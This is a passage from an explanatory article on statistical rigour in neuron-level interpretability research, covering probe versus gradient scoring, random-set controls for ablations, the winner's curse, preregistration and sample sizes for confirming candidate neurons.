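Random guessing would get 50%, so the probes' score needs explaining. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation changed every token except the first. If a latent was inactive at the last token, its probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Their steering tests offer a fairer comparison because they changed only the last token. When they moved a latent by an amount equal to its highest observed activation, the gradient predicted the direction correctly for 95 to 98% of the latents selected by their discovery method, and the probes for 65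 to 83%. Probes therefore carry some information about interventions, but much less than gradients do.

Gradients are also limited because they describe the effects of small changes. When the team steered by five times the highest activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its size for most latents.

The choice of score also affects which latents a researcher selects. In another test, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten latents per task on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference in class means in 24 of the 28, but that advantage was not significant after correction for the five methods compared. The team reports that it decided on this test after seeing its main results. A larger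 effect may also come from damage to the model, so it isn't always more useful.

### When an intervention is good evidence

Intervening on a neuron can rule out explanations that labelled data can't, however many examples there are. If a researcher sets the neuron's activation directly and behaviour changes, an accidental difference between the two sets of examples, such as length, can't explain the change.

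Different interventions support different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. Researchers test necessity by ablating the component, and sufficiency by copying its activation from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that even a component with a clear effect may matter for fluent text in general, and calls for controls specific to the variable the researcher claims to have found.

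A small search can meet these requirements. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that when they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic, it sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. To find latents involved in this behaviour, they took one answer to each of 38 prompts, shuffled the answers so that each went with the wrong prompt, and found 26 latents that differed between matched and mismatched pairs.

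When McKenzie and colleagues set the 26 latents to zero, the share of answers with a new attempt fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, in about 4,900 answers per condition. That test reused the 38 prompts from the search. But they also ablated random latents, which produced no reduction, and tried new prompts, where successful self-corrections fell by 30 to 45%. They claim only that removing this set reduces explicit self-correction. They dropped the name "off-topic detectors" for the latents, partly because about half were more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones.

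A study that tests chosen neurons by zeroing them should compare the damage with that from many random sets of neurons, because any single random set may be unusually damaging. Wilam zeroed the neurons that responded most to each of 16 elements of Python and compared the damage with that from 200 random sets of the same size. In the fully pretrained model, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the prediction error more than the average random set did for 14 of the 16 elements, but a few random sets had very large effects. The random neurons should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones and have similar typical activations, since zeroing a neuron that is usually near zero changes almost nothing.

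Researchers also lose the benefit of intervening if they try many interventions and report only the best. Suppose a researcher ablates 100 neurons one at a time, testing each ablation on 50 questions. None of the ablations makes the model better or worse on average, but each changes whether the answer is right on a random 10% of questions. The net change in the number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. The ablation that looks most harmful will typically reduce the number of correct answers by about five, or 10 percentage points. This is the winner's curse again, so the researcher has to repeat that ablation on new questions.

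### The case for small exploratory studies

Small searches are still worth doing despite these problems. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for computer scientists, distinguishes exploratory research, which starts without a set hypothesis and looks for questions worth asking, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis. A search for neurons is usually exploratory and can be very efficient.

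In the running example, a search with 20 examples per class at p < 0.001 returns 17 real neurons and 100 null ones. This list is too unreliable to report as findings, but it works well as a list of candidates. One in seven is real, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole model, and the next study has to test only 117 neurons. The search misses most of the real neurons, but this is acceptable for a researcher who only wants a few good candidates.

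Some effects are also so large that a handful of prompts is enough to find them. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are among the most active whatever the model is doing, using four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the search identified 30 neurons out of more than 1.2 million, a total that includes the channels of the attention blocks. When the team repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the resulting sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 74% to 97%, depending on the model. Zeroing the neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks.

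The team chose how many neurons to remove by trying several amounts and watching the results, so it was bound to find some drop in accuracy. But a fall to zero is far too large to be luck. On a multiple-choice test, where guessing gets about a quarter right, a score of zero also suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. Removing the same number of random neurons did much less harm, but was not always harmless. In Qwen3-8B, it cut accuracy on one mathematics test from 94% to 64%.

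Four prompts were enough here because the search ranked neurons by their usual activity rather than comparing two behaviours. Usual activity varies enormously between neurons, and the activity of these neurons varies very little between prompts. The difference between a neuron's activation on lies and on honest answers is usually much smaller than its ordinary variation, so four prompts are unlikely to be enough to find lying neurons.

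The efficiency of exploratory work depends on honest labelling. A search is not honestly labelled if the methods section describes it as exploratory but the title presents "lying neurons" as a finding. Readers also need to know how many attempts were made. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and which models they used during development. It was designed for experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to searches for neurons, where another version also takes very little effort to run and leaves no trace in the final paper.

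A paper can include both analyses planned in advance and analyses chosen after seeing the results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers evaluate automatic descriptions of neurons, registered two sets of follow-up experiments with decision rules before running them, and added the outcomes without editing the rules. It lists separately the analyses that came after the results were known, so readers can weigh each result accordingly.

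### A follow-up with the neurons named in advance

A researcher who wants to confirm a candidate neuron should write down the test plan before collecting new examples. The plan should name the model, the layer and number of each neuron, and the expected direction, for example "more active on lies". It should also state how to combine activations across tokens, which examples to exclude, which statistical test to run and what result would count as a failure.

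Predicting the direction of a difference in advance allows a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer examples. If a researcher predicts that a neuron will be more active on dishonest answers and it turns out to be more active on honest ones, the prediction has failed, and the researcher can't switch direction afterwards.

The table shows how many independent examples per class are needed for an 80% chance of confirming each real neuron, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of neurons named.

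| Neurons tested | True d = 0.8 | True d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, direction named | 21 | 51 |
| 10, directions named | 39 | 96 |
| 117, directions named | 58 | 143 |
| 100,000, either direction | 114 | 282 |

Twenty examples per class are far too few to find a neuron with d = 0.8 among 100,000, but nearly enough to confirm one identified beforehand.

For Enkhbayar's question, each example would have to be a separate text. Confirming ten named neurons with d = 0.8 would take about 39 passages by different human authors and 39 by several AI models given different instructions. One chunk from each passage would be enough. The researcher could control for subject and length by giving a model the opening of each human passage and asking it to continue for the same number of words. If all the AI passages came from GPT-4, the study could support a claim about GPT-4's prose but not about AI prose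 in general.

A causal follow-up often needs far more data, especially when the behaviour is rare. A researcher would need about 2,100 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.4% to 5.5%, the effect that McKenzie and colleagues found. The researcher should decide in advance which neurons to change and by how much, and for comparison should also test at least 19 random sets of neurons, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05.

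### The least evidence for each claim

The requirements below are minimums. In every row, n is the number of independent sources, and the count of comparisons includes analyses the researcher tried but did not report.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| These neurons are worth testing | A ranked list labelled as exploratory, with the number of neurons and analyses searched |
| Some neurons discriminate between these two sets of examples | The whole search does better than the same search on labels shuffled by source |
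| This particular neuron discriminates | It passes a correction for everything searched, or a test on new examples with the neuron and direction named in advance |
| Its effect is d = 0.8 | An estimate and confidence interval from examples that played no part in choosing it |
| It tracks the behaviour, not just this dataset | The effect holds in several new datasets that don't share the obvious confounds |
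| These are *the* neurons for the behaviour | Searches on fresh examples return the same set, and a search that excludes the set finds no good substitute |
| Changing these neurons changes the behaviour | A larger effect on fresh prompts than many matched random sets have |
| The model uses these neurons specifically for this behaviour | The same intervention leaves other abilities intact, and copying the neurons' activations into another run carries the behaviour with it |
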